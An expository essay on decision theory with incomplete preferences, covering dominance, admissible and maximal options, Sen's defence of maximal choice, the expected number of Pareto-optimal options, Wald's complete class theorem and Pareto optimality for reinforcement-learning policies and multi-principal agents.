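# Dominance, admissible options and how to choose among them when preferences are incomplete

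## Preferences, dominance and admissible options

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, and its standard version assumes the agent can rank any two of them or else call them equally good. A dominance criterion doesn't require a complete ranking. An agent who follows it rejects an option only when some available alternative is at least as good in every relevant respect and better in at least one. Someone with two job offers can turn down the one with lower pay and longer hours without deciding what an hour of free time is worth. If the better-paid job also has the longer hours, dominance rules out neither offer. Often several options remain, each better than the others in some respect, and the agent still has to choose one.

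### Menus, preferences and dominance

The menu is the set of options available in one decision. The notation x ≽ y means that the agent considers x at least as good as y. Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y but not y ≽ x. Indifference, x ~ y, means that both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold. Preferences are complete if at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds for every pair of options, and transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. Two options are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other, so preferences are incomplete when some pair of options is incomparable.

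An example menu has four options, each scored on two objectives (pay and free time, if the options are jobs): A = (8, 2), A+ = (8.5, 2.5), B = (2, 8) and C = (4, 4).

The scores are utilities in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 theory assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent ranks lotteries by their average, or expected, number. Someone who cared only about the first objective would therefore be indifferent between C for certain and a lottery giving A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, because the lottery's expected score is 8/3 + 4/3 = 4, the same as C's. If the scores were in euros or hours, equal averages would not imply indifference, since a person may value the first thousand euros more than the ninth. Nothing so far fixes a rate of exchange between the objectives, so an 8 on the first cannot be compared with an 8 on the second.

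One option dominates another if it scores at least as high on both objectives and higher on at least one. A+ dominates A because it scores half a point higher on each. This is the only case of dominance on the menu. A+ scores 6.5 higher than B on the first objective but 5.5 lower on the second, and 4.5 higher than C on the first but 1.5 lower on the second. B scores 2 lower than C on the first and 4 higher on the second. The admissible options are those that nothing else on the menu dominates, here A+, B and C. Admissibility is relative to the menu. If A+ were removed, A would become admissible, although it would be no better than before.

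None of the three is optimal, because an optimal option must be at least as good as every other on the menu. Neither A+ nor B is at least as good as the other, and C is not at least as good as either. Maximality, the rule that Amartya Sen defended, still lets the agent choose any admissible option. Gray explains in *Rational Choice*, a set of course slides on Sen's work, that admissible options exist as long as strict preferences never form a cycle. There may be no optimal option, however, simply because some comparisons are missing.

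### Incomparable is not tied

A and B are not necessarily equal just because neither dominates the other. The small-improvement test considers a slight improvement to one of them. If A and B were equal, the improved option would have to be better than the other, so if it is not, they are not equal.

1. Neither A nor B dominates the other.
2. A+ dominates A.
3. A+ does not dominate B, since 2.5 is less than 8.
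4. Suppose A and B were tied. Then A+ ≻ A and A ~ B, and transitivity gives A+ ≻ B, which contradicts step 3.

So A and B are incomparable. According to *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at the idea in 1954, R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa took it up in 1974. Joseph Raz's later example has become the usual one: a person finds neither a career as a lawyer nor one as a clarinettist better, and a slightly improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.

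Recording every incomparable pair as a tie doesn't change which options an agent may choose from a single menu, but it can make the ranking intransitive. Gray reports Sen's result that the admissible options are always the same as the optimal options after this relabelling. On the four-option menu, both sets contain A+, B and C. The relabelled ranking contains A ~ B and B ~ A+, so transitivity would require A ~ A+, yet A+ is strictly better than A. No assignment of one number to each option can represent this ranking, because A and A+ would both need the same number as B.

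Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that the test assumes transitivity. If we keep the first three steps but assume completeness instead, A and B must be tied, so transitivity fails. We therefore can't decide from the hard case alone which of the two principles to give up. Raleigh also cites an experiment by Messerli and Reuter (2016), which suggests that a large majority of people would violate transitivity in such cases. He also cites a reply by Donald Regan, who holds that a fully rational person would never form these three judgements and would only be unsure how the options compare.

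The worry doesn't apply to dominance itself. If x scores at least as high as y on each objective, and y scores at least as high as z, then x scores at least as high as z on each, so dominance is transitive even though it is incomplete. Raleigh's point matters for the further claim that a reasonable person's preferences, all things considered, can also be incomplete. Anyone who makes that claim needs a separate reason to keep transitivity.

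### Sets of utilities

Dominance between scores is a special case of a more general rule. Give the first objective a weight w between 0 and 1, give the second the weight 1 − w, and add:

u_w(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂.

Each weighting w produces one complete ranking. Under the unanimity rule, the agent prefers one option to another only if every weighting in a given set ranks them in that order. For weak preference, x ≽ y exactly when u_w(x) ≥ u_w(y) for all w in the set.

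| Option | Scores | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2) | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| A+ | (8.5, 2.5) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| B | (2, 8) | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If the set contains every weight from 0 to 1, unanimity and dominance coincide. Weights of 1 and 0 each count only one of the two scores, so unanimity requires x to score at least as high as y on both. If it does, its weighted average is at least as high as y's at every weight. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) applies the same idea to society, replacing objectives with the utilities of different people. The full set of weights then yields Pareto dominance, which ranks x above y when x is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Preferences become more incomplete as the set of weights grows.

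Now suppose the agent can rule out every weight below 0.4 and above 0.6. Each total changes linearly with w, so it is enough to check 0.4 and 0.6. A+ and B both beat C at each of these weights, so C is no longer admissible when options are compared by their totals under the remaining weights, though it was when they were compared by their raw scores. A+ and B stay incomparable, since B leads at 0.4 and A+ at 0.6. If the only remaining weight is 0.5, the preferences become complete. A and B are then really tied, at 5, so the small improvement breaks the tie and puts A+ ahead of B.

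A completion is a complete ranking that keeps every preference already held and fills the gaps. Every weight strictly between 0 and 1 gives a completion of the dominance ordering. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, recall Szpilrajn's theorem, which says that any transitive ordering in which each option is at least as good as itself has a completion. But a completion cannot replace the original preferences. At w = 0.5, A+ scores higher than B, and an observer who had only those scores would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers A+. Representing the gap requires a set of utility functions.

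Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, opened this line of work with a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's and makes no use of completeness. The theorem about sets came later, from Shapley and Baucells (1998) and from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004). Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state it for lotteries over finitely many outcomes. Four conditions apply to the agent's preferences:

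- reflexivity: every lottery is at least as good as itself;
- transitivity;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged;
- continuity, which rules out sudden reversals as probabilities shift by tiny amounts.

Preferences meet all four if and only if there is a convex set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

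p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

The preferences are complete just in case a single utility function will do.

Independence makes the comparison of p with q depend only on the direction of p − q. The differences that count as improvements, or at least as no loss, form a closed convex cone, a wedge with its tip at zero. Any such cone is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it, and each half-space corresponds to one utility function. So p − q lies in the cone exactly when p has at least as much expected utility as q under every one of these functions, which is unanimity. With two objectives and all weights allowed, the cone of score changes is the quadrant in which neither score falls. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6 the cone is wider, and with a single weight it is a half-plane, so every change is an improvement, a loss or neutral.

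An option scoring (9, 2) dominates one scoring (8, 2), but the two have equal totals at w = 0, so one utility function in the set does not reflect the agent's strict preference for the first option. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, characterises the preferences that can be represented by a compact set of utility functions, each of which preserves strict preferences as well as indifferences.

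### Sets of probabilities

An agent may know exactly what it values and still be unable to compare two options because it has no settled view of how likely the outcomes are. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, models this case. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where it does not. Bewley drops completeness from the standard theory of subjective probability, which yields a closed convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent strictly prefers x to y exactly when x has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Hill (2016) calls this the unanimity multi-prior model, where a prior is a probability distribution held before the evidence comes in.

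The same calculations apply to the four options if each pair of scores represents an option's utilities in two possible states of the world and w is the probability of the first state. An agent whose probabilities for the first state run from 0.4 to 0.6 prefers A+ and B to C and has no preference between A+ and B.

Bewley shows how the width of an agent's range of probabilities affects how it compares a bet with certain amounts of utility. Consider a bet that yields one unit of utility in the first state and nothing in the second. If the agent's probabilities for the first state range from 0.4 to 0.6, it prefers a certain 0.7 units to the bet, and prefers the bet to a certain 0.3. It has no preference between the bet and a certain 0.5, and raising the 0.5 to 0.51 changes nothing, as expected under the small-improvement test. An agent with a single probability would switch at one amount, whereas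 Bewley's agent has a lower and an upper threshold, and its preferences are complete only if the two are equal.

In *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012), Ok, Ortoleva and Riella call a set of probabilities "indecisiveness in beliefs" and a set of utilities "indecisiveness in tastes". The two have the same logical form, and the unanimity rule treats them alike. The rule differs from E-admissibility, which requires an option to be best under at least one weighting or probability in the set.

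### Why preferences may be incomplete

Some writers trace the gaps to the values themselves. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) starts from the idea that items are incommensurable when they "lack a common measure", though she warns that philosophers have used the word for a jumble of loosely related ideas. A standard example is a pair of acts, one promoting equality and the other liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a plurality of values is not enough on its own, since people do compare options that realise quite different values. Philosophers also disagree about what the small-improvement cases reveal. John Broome and others attribute them to vagueness, on the view that it is indeterminate which option is better, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Chang argues that the options may be "on a par", which she takes to be a fourth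 way of comparing alongside better, worse and equal. She therefore reserves "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation of any kind, whereas decision theorists need a broader term that covers all options that are neither ranked nor tied.

Preferences can also be incomplete because of the agent's own judgement. According to Gray, Sen distinguishes tentative incompleteness, where the agent has not yet reached a comparison, from assertive incompleteness, where the agent denies that there is one to reach. More thought or evidence might narrow the set of weights when the incompleteness is tentative, but not when it is assertive. Bewley goes further and finds no normative justification for requiring completeness when probabilities are unknown. Danan and colleagues observe that a planner may have only partial knowledge of people's preferences, even when those preferences are complete.

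An agent can also have several members, as in Nishimura and Ok's examples of a board of directors and a family. On a board of two, one member might care only about the first objective and the other only about the second. Each has complete preferences. Both would replace A with A+, but they disagree about A+ and B, so the board's unanimous preferences are exactly the dominance ordering. A larger board could vote, but majority rule can again violate transitivity. With three members and three options, majorities can prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

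## Why knowing the admissible options does not settle the choice

On the four-option menu, dominance rules out A = (8, 2) and leaves A+ = (8.5, 2.5), B = (2, 8) and C = (4, 4). It gives no reason to take one of these three instead of another. The example generalises into an argument against treating dominance as a complete decision theory:

1. A decision theory should guide an agent's choice from any menu.
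2. Dominance returns a set of admissible options, often with more than one member.
3. When the agent's objectives conflict, that set is large.
4. Its members differ in ways that matter to the agent.
5. So when the agent takes one of them, something other than dominance has made the choice.

Two admissible options are enough to leave the choice unsettled, so the size of the set only affects how many options are left to choose among once the dominated ones are removed. The argument depends more on the options differing in ways that matter. A shopper facing two identical tins of soup also has more than one admissible option, but nobody expects decision theory to select one. An agent that takes A+ instead of B, however, gains on one objective and loses on the other, and it cares about both.

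### Three senses of "complete"

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what a complete decision theory has to provide. There are at least three candidates:

- **Permission:** on every menu, the theory permits at least one option.
- **Equality:** whenever the theory permits several options, they are equally good by the agent's own preferences.
- **Explanation:** the theory, together with the agent's preferences and the menu, explains why the agent took one permitted option and not another.

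Standard expected utility theory provides permission and equality on any finite menu, since at least one option has the highest expected utility and any others with that score are equally good. It doesn't always provide explanation. If an agent weights the two objectives equally, A and B both total 5, and the theory can't explain why the agent takes A. But the agent loses nothing by taking either one, and a missing explanation is a serious gap only when the permitted options are not equally good.

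Maximality permits at least one option on every finite menu. An option with the highest total score is always admissible, because any option that dominated it would have a higher total. On the example menu the totals are 10 for A, 11 for A+, 10 for B and 8 for C, so A+ must be admissible. (The sum only proves that an admissible option exists, and it doesn't make A+ better than B.) An infinite menu may have no admissible option. If the menu consisted of an option scoring (t, t) for every number t below 1, each option would be dominated by one with a slightly larger t.

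On the same menu, A+ and B are incomparable rather than equally good, so an agent who treated them as interchangeable would be adding a judgement that does not follow from dominance.

Maximality also fails to explain why an agent picks one admissible option over another. Suppose two agents have the same scores and the same preferences, but one takes A+ and the other takes B. Both comply with maximality, so whatever accounts for the difference lies outside the theory. It could be a coin toss, a habit or even the order of a list. A program that works out the admissible options and returns the first one will return A+ if it sorts them by name, and B if it sorts them by their second score.

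Maximality explains why neither agent took A. The agent who took A+ can also point to a real advantage, A+'s 8.5 on the first objective, but maximality can't explain why that advantage outweighed B's 8 on the second.

### How many options survive

Computer scientists have studied the size of admissible sets because databases raise the same problem. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (Chen, Hwang and Tsai, 2009) describes travellers looking for a hotel on the Côte d'Azur that is cheap and close to the beach. A search engine could hide every hotel that another one beats on both counts. How much this shortens the list depends on the number of hotels, the number of criteria and how the criteria are related.

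The simplest model has n options with scores on d objectives. The scores are independent, so a high score on one objective carries no information about the others, and no two options have the same score on any objective. Let E(n, d) be the expected number of admissible options. With one objective only the top scorer survives, so E(n, 1) = 1. For more objectives,

E(n, d) = E(1, d − 1)/1 + E(2, d − 1)/2 + … + E(n, d − 1)/n.

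*Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets* (Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz, 2004) states an equivalent formula under these assumptions. The derivation ranks the options from highest to lowest on the last objective. Only options ranked above the k-th can dominate it, and they do so exactly when they also beat it on all the other d − 1 objectives. The k-th option is therefore admissible exactly when it is admissible among the first k options on those d − 1 objectives. Since the scores are independent, an option's rank carries no information about its other scores, so each of the first k options is equally likely to be one of the E(k, d − 1) options expected to be admissible on those objectives. The k-th option's chance of being admissible is thus E(k, d − 1)/k, and adding up these chances for all the options gives the formula.

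For two objectives, the sum is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* also gives for this case. With 1,000 options, it is about 7.5. Substituting the two-objective values into the formula gives about 29 for three objectives.

Independent objectives do not conflict, so Chen and colleagues also consider options drawn at random under a cap on the total score, where a high score on one objective leaves less room for the others. If an option's total falls short of the cap by a fraction s, another random option dominates it with probability s^d, where d is the number of objectives. With three objectives and a shortfall of a tenth, that probability is one in a thousand, and there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of 999 other options dominates it. The expected numbers, calculated from the formulas for the two models, are as follows.

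| Objectives | Admissible out of 1,000, independent scores | Admissible out of 1,000, capped total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 55 |
| 3 | 29 | 242 |
| 6 | 270 | 863 |
| 10 | 765 | 997 |

If every option used the whole budget, all 1,000 would be admissible, because an option could gain on one objective only by losing on another. But if all the objectives ranked the options in the same order, only one would be admissible.

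Adding options increases the number that survive but reduces their share. With n options and d independent objectives, the number of survivors grows roughly like (log n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!, where log is the natural logarithm. For two objectives, going from a thousand options to a million raises the number only from 7.5 to about 14. Chen and colleagues calculate that with ten objectives, about 1.1 million out of 100 million options survive. Under the capped total, the number grows faster, in proportion to the square root of n for two objectives.

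Adding objectives has the opposite effect on the share. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that with independent scores dominance nearly disappears once the number of objectives passes about 2·log₂ n, which is about 20 for 1,000 options. Counting pairs shows why. One option beats another on all 20 objectives with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A menu of 1,000 options contains 999,000 ordered pairs, so on average it contains just under one case of dominance. Ilienko and Jin also show that, near the threshold, the number of dominated options approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. So with 20 objectives, roughly four in ten such menus would contain no dominated option.

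Real menus are not random samples. People tend to drop obviously inferior options before drawing up a shortlist, which makes the admissible share larger. Options that do well on one objective can also do well on another, as when a well-made product is both durable and pleasant to use, and this makes the share smaller. The models support the claim that conflicting objectives leave a large admissible set, but having more than one objective is not enough to produce one. With two independent objectives, dominance removes more than 99 per cent of a thousand options, although the agent must still choose among the seven or eight that remain.

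### When dominance excludes too little

In statistics, an option can be admissible even though hardly anyone would recommend it. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate the unknown mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1. The options are estimators, which are rules that turn data into a guess. The respects of comparison are the possible values of θ. At each value, an estimator's score is its risk, the average squared error of its guesses, so lower scores are better.

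The rule "always guess 3" estimates a normal mean θ without using the data. Its risk is (θ − 3)², which is 49 when θ = 10, while the average of 100 observations has a risk of 0.01 whatever θ is. Even so, "always guess 3" is admissible. It has zero risk when θ = 3, so any rule that dominated it would also need zero risk there, and would therefore have to guess 3 with probability one when θ = 3. But any set of possible data with probability one under one of these normal distributions has probability one under all of them, so that rule would guess 3 with probability one whatever θ is, and its risk would never be lower. A statistician who was certain in advance that θ was 3 would choose "always guess 3", which is a simple instance of the connection Abraham Wald established between admissible procedures and prior probabilities.

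Dominance can also exclude a sensible rule while keeping the rule of always guessing 3. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, considered estimating several unrelated means at once from one observation of each. The usual method takes each observation as the estimate of its own mean. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, this method is admissible for one or two means but inadmissible for three or more. Guessing 3 for every mean is admissible however many there are, by the same argument as before. Stein adds that the usual method is the best of those whose estimates shift with the data when the zero point of the scale moves. With three or more means, then, requiring admissibility rules out the one natural method that avoids an arbitrary choice, and every admissible method involves such a choice, for example of a point towards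 which it pulls the estimates.

For an agent that might face any computable environment, dominance excludes nothing. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy specifies an action after every possible history, and its value in an environment is its expected reward, with later rewards usually discounted. Leike and Hutter's "Pareto optimal" policies are the admissible ones when each environment counts as one respect of comparison. The proof shows that every policy is admissible in this sense:

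1. Suppose policy Q dominates policy P. Q then does better than P in some environment, so at some point the two act differently while there are still rewards to gain.
2. Take the earliest such point, along with the history that leads up to it.
3. Construct an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes P's next action, and reward 0 forever if it takes any other.
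4. P has a higher value than Q in this environment, so Q does not dominate P after all.

Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments". Each is computable even if P is not, because a program for it needs to store only a finite history and a single action. Since each has only finitely many states, the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI, his theoretical model of an ideal agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, is Pareto optimal. By the 2015 theorem, a policy of doing nothing is also Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

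An agent can rank policies by their expected value under a prior over environments, but Leike and Hutter show that the ranking depends heavily on the prior. For any computable policy, there is a prior that gives some weight to every computable environment and under which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. An agent can also exclude environments it considers too far-fetched, but then it relies on a judgement about environments as well as on dominance.

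An option is undominated if, for each rival, it does better in at least one respect. This condition is easier to meet when options are compared in more respects. In the estimation problem every possible mean counts as a respect, and in Leike and Hutter's theorem every computable environment does, which is why such poor options remain admissible.

### Sen's defence of the maximal choice

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, claims that reasoning about a choice can properly end once it has identified a maximal option, meaning one that is admissible under the agent's preferences. He rejects the assumption that such reasoning is unfinished until it has identified an optimal option. Sen had developed the formal distinction between maximal and optimal choice earlier, including in the 1997 article *Maximization and the Act of Choice*.

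Sen's main example concerns a man called Ashraf. A terrorist group threatens to destroy the historic city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can prevent one of these events but not both. He has good reasons on each side, and after thinking as hard as he can, he does not judge either outcome to be at least as good as the other. Sen insists that Ashraf leaves the pair unranked because of his reasoning, not out of laziness. Ashraf can still rank many other pairs. For instance, he would let Nineveh be destroyed to save the whole of Syria. If his options also included outcomes worse than both, such as the destruction of all of Iraq, he would have enough reason to avoid those and choose one of the original two.

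Sen argues that Ashraf has not left a question unanswered, because every comparison has an answer. It is incorrect to say that the loss of Nineveh is at least as good as the loss of a thousand lives, and it is also incorrect to say the reverse. Anyone who insists that one of the two statements must be correct has to give a reason. It is not enough that a complete ranking would make decisions easier, because whether a decision needs a complete ranking is the point in dispute. Sen also doesn't attribute the problem to the lack of a common unit. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them without one.

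Sen makes a related point about tentative incompleteness, which more information or thought could remove. Investigating further may be good advice, but an agent who has to act now still needs to know what to do now. His example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which to eat. Sen prefers to suppose that one stack was probably larger or more luscious and the ass couldn't work out which, though people often tell the story as one of indifference between equally good stacks. On Sen's reading, the ass "died for the cause of 'optimal choice'", when going to either stack would have been better than starving.

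Suppose the left stack scores (8, 2) for quantity and quality, the right stack scores (2, 8) and starving scores (0, 0). Neither stack dominates the other, but both dominate starving. By starving, the ass chooses a dominated option, so we can say what it did wrong without ranking the stacks. It could have picked one at random. This assumes that waiting is worse than taking either stack. If waiting a few minutes did little harm and might reveal which stack was better, it could be admissible too.

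Sen's larger purpose is to defend partial agreement about justice. Adam Smith, the Marquis de Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for the abolition of slavery without first agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like. Sen imagines that Smith would have given markets a larger role after abolition than Wollstonecraft would have liked, but both could rank abolition above slavery. Many urgent decisions are between a clearly inferior status quo and an improvement. An incomplete ranking is enough to settle these, but not to choose between Smith's version of society after abolition and Wollstonecraft's.

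### How much of the argument the defence answers

Sen's defence succeeds if a complete theory only has to permit at least one option on every menu. Neither Ashraf nor the ass is at an impasse, because an agent can act reasonably without an optimal option. The argument does not show that someone who follows maximality must be paralysed.

Sen's account requires that the permitted options not be equally good, since Ashraf explicitly declines to call the two losses equal. Sen also concedes that our choice among the maximal alternatives "cannot be guided by reasoning alone". He therefore accepts that these options can differ in ways that matter and that something besides the ranking settles which one the agent takes, but he denies that this counts against the theory. He and the critic disagree about the first premise, in particular about how much guidance a decision theory should provide.

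There is a good case for the modest standard. If Ashraf's values really don't favour saving Nineveh over saving the thousand people, a theory that prescribed one of these choices would go beyond his values. Expected utility theory can prescribe a choice here only by assuming that his preferences are complete, and Sen points out that nobody has shown they must be.

Permission alone, however, is a very low standard, because a rule that permitted every option on every menu would meet it. By Leike and Hutter's theorem, maximality permits every policy when an agent compares policies by dominance across all computable environments. A defender of this standard therefore has to add that the agent should apply maximality only after its ranking includes everything its reasoning supports.

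Sen's examples meet that condition, because Ashraf's ranking already contains all his judgements about lives, cities and countries. A ranking based only on dominance between scores may not meet it. The agent whose weights run from 0.4 to 0.6 has reason to reject C, but if it looked only at the raw scores, it might choose C against its own considered preferences. An agent with evidence about its surroundings could also dismiss many of the buddy environments that protect bad policies. Sen's defence covers an agent that has reasoned as far as it can, but it does not justify stopping at dominance when further judgements are available.

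Even after those judgements, the agent with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 still has to choose between A+ and B, and the demand for an explanation is hardest to dismiss in this case. Suppose two officials share Ashraf's values and face his decision, and one saves the city while the other saves the thousand people. Each can show that the choice was permissible and give a weighty reason for it, but neither can use the shared ranking to explain to those who suffered the loss why the decision went against them. Sen acknowledges in a footnote that a "big normative question" remains about what the right thing to do would be, given that the ranking is incomplete, and he credits Isaac Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986) with analysing it.

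## When choosing an admissible option amounts to choosing weights

If an agent can choose lotteries over its options as well as the options themselves, then for any admissible option it takes, there are weights on its objectives that give that option the highest total. This follows from a theorem about convex sets. The agent may never have thought about weights, but someone who held those weights could have made the same choice. So an official who rejects only dominated options may not avoid the hard judgement of how much of one objective to give up for a gain on another, such as how many lives a historic city is worth, even though nobody has to state it.

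### The weights that fit each option

On the example menu, with weight w on the first objective, A+ totals 2.5 + 6w and B totals 8 − 6w. The two are equal when w is about 0.458.

| Option | Scores | Total at weight w | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | (8.5, 2.5) | 2.5 + 6w | w is at least 0.458 |
| B | (2, 8) | 8 − 6w | w is at most 0.458 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | never |
| Fair coin between A+ and B | (5.25, 5.25) | 5.25 | w is exactly 0.458 |

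C totals 4 at every weight, while the better of A+ and B always totals at least 5.25. So A+ and B are E-admissible and C is not, even though none of the three dominates another on the raw scores.

The fair coin, which gives A+ on heads and B on tails, dominates C. Its expected score is (8.5 + 2)/2 = 5.25 on the first objective and (2.5 + 8)/2 = 5.25 on the second. Both are higher than C's 4, and von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities rank lotteries by expected score. Any other lottery that gives A+ with a probability between 0.31 and 0.72, and B otherwise, also beats C on both objectives. C is admissible only if the menu excludes all such lotteries.

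A better compromise, scoring (5.5, 5.5), would not be ruled out, because no lottery between A+ and B scores as high on both objectives. It would be best for every w from 0.417 to 0.5.

C is not best at any weight, and a lottery dominates it. On a finite menu, each of these facts implies the other. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) states this result as the Wald–Pearce lemma, in terms of beliefs about the state of the world. An action is not a best response to any belief if and only if some mixed strategy (a lottery over actions) does strictly better in every state. The arithmetic is the same when objectives replace states.

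The proof uses a game. One player picks a lottery over A+ and B and wins the amount by which it beats C, while an opponent picks w to keep that amount small. The fair coin guarantees the first player 1.25. The opponent can hold the gain to 1.25 by setting w to 0.458, where A+ and B both total 5.25. In a finite game of this kind, the most the first player can guarantee always equals the lowest cap the opponent can enforce. So if at each weight some option beats C, a single lottery beats C at all of them.

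### The supporting-hyperplane argument

The general argument treats each option as a point whose coordinates are its scores.

1. Suppose the agent can mix any two available options in any proportion. The available points then form a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
2. Take an admissible point x. The points that beat x on every objective also form a convex set, and none of them is available.
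3. A straight line can separate two convex sets that do not overlap. (With three objectives it is a plane, and with more a hyperplane.) This one passes through x, with the available points on one side and the better points on the other.
4. All points on the line have the same weighted sum, for some pair of weights. Neither weight can be negative, because the better points extend without limit in the direction of each objective, and a negative weight would put some of them on the wrong side.
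5. No available point therefore has a higher weighted sum than x.

On the example menu, the upper edge of the available set runs from B to A+. Moving from B to A+ gains 6.5 on the first objective and loses 5.5 on the second. A line through the coin's point has to lie along this edge, so w must be 0.458. At the corner A+, the line can tilt from that slope to vertical, so A+ fits every weight from 0.458 to 1.

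An option with the highest weighted total can be inadmissible if one of the weights is zero. At w = 1, an option scoring (8.5, 1) would tie with A+ for the highest total, although A+ dominates it. If both weights are positive, any option with the highest total is admissible, but some admissible options may not have the highest total under any such weights. For example, if the available points formed the quarter disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 with non-negative scores, (1, 0) would be admissible but would have the highest total only at w = 1.

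Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, close the gap by maximising in rounds. The first round maximises one weighted sum, and each later round maximises another among the options that tied. Every weight in the last round must be positive. A point in a closed convex set is admissible exactly when it survives some such sequence. In the tie at w = 1, a second round with positive weights would keep A+ and drop (8.5, 1). Their results also imply that one round with positive weights is enough for a finite menu with all its lotteries, so an agent choosing an admissible option from such a menu always acts as if it gave every objective positive weight.

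### Wald's complete class theorem

In statistics, the scores are risks in the possible states of the world, and the weights are the probabilities that a prior assigns to those states. A Bayes procedure minimises average risk under some prior. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, shows that, "under some weak conditions", for any non-Bayes procedure there is a Bayes procedure whose risk is no higher in any state. Even a statistician who distrusts priors can thus ignore non-Bayes procedures without losing anything. Statisticians also allow procedures that randomise, which makes the set of attainable risks convex, just as lotteries make the menu convex.

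How weak the conditions are depends on the problem. According to Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, when there are finitely many states and losses are finite, every admissible procedure is Bayes, and every Bayes procedure is admissible if its prior gives each state a positive probability. If the prior gives some state zero probability, a Bayes procedure can be inadmissible, for the same reason that (8.5, 1) ties with A+ at w = 1. According to *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021), a procedure is also admissible if it is the only Bayes procedure for its prior.

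With infinitely many states, the theorem needs assumptions about compactness and continuity, and Duanmu and Roy point out that Wald's own assumptions exclude the standard problem of estimating a normal mean under squared error. The usual estimate from one observation is the observation itself, which is admissible but not Bayes. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance K, the Bayes estimate is the observation multiplied by K/(K + 1). This fraction is 50 per cent when K = 1 and 99 per cent when K = 99, but it is below 100 per cent for every K. The Bayes estimate would equal the observation only under a prior spread evenly over the entire number line, and no probability distribution can be spread that way.

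Some versions of the theorem therefore show only that an admissible procedure is a limit of Bayes procedures. Such a limit can be inadmissible, as is the usual method for estimating three or more means, which Stein showed to be inadmissible. Duanmu and Roy link Bayes procedures and admissibility more closely by allowing priors with infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. They use these priors to characterise the procedures that no rival improves on by some fixed amount in every state, a class slightly larger than that of the admissible procedures.

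### Principals who disagree about the facts

The weights have been fixed so far, but they can change when an agent acts for several people with different beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider an agent, such as a jointly owned robot, that serves two principals. If policies are compared by each principal's expected utility, calculated with that principal's own beliefs, the admissible policies are the Pareto-optimal ones. When the principals share the same beliefs, John Harsanyi's theorem on aggregating utilities applies, and a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities.

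In their example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares about its colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects a utility of 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which works like a bet on the cake's colour.

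A robot that applied fixed weights after seeing the cake could not achieve this. Whatever the cake's colour, it would give Alice everything if her weight were above 2/3, give Bob everything if her weight were below 1/3, and split the cake in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but either Alice or Bob would still expect no more than 20.

Critch and Russell prove that the robot has to change the weights as it observes. At each step a Pareto-optimal policy chooses the action that maximises

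w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁ + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂.

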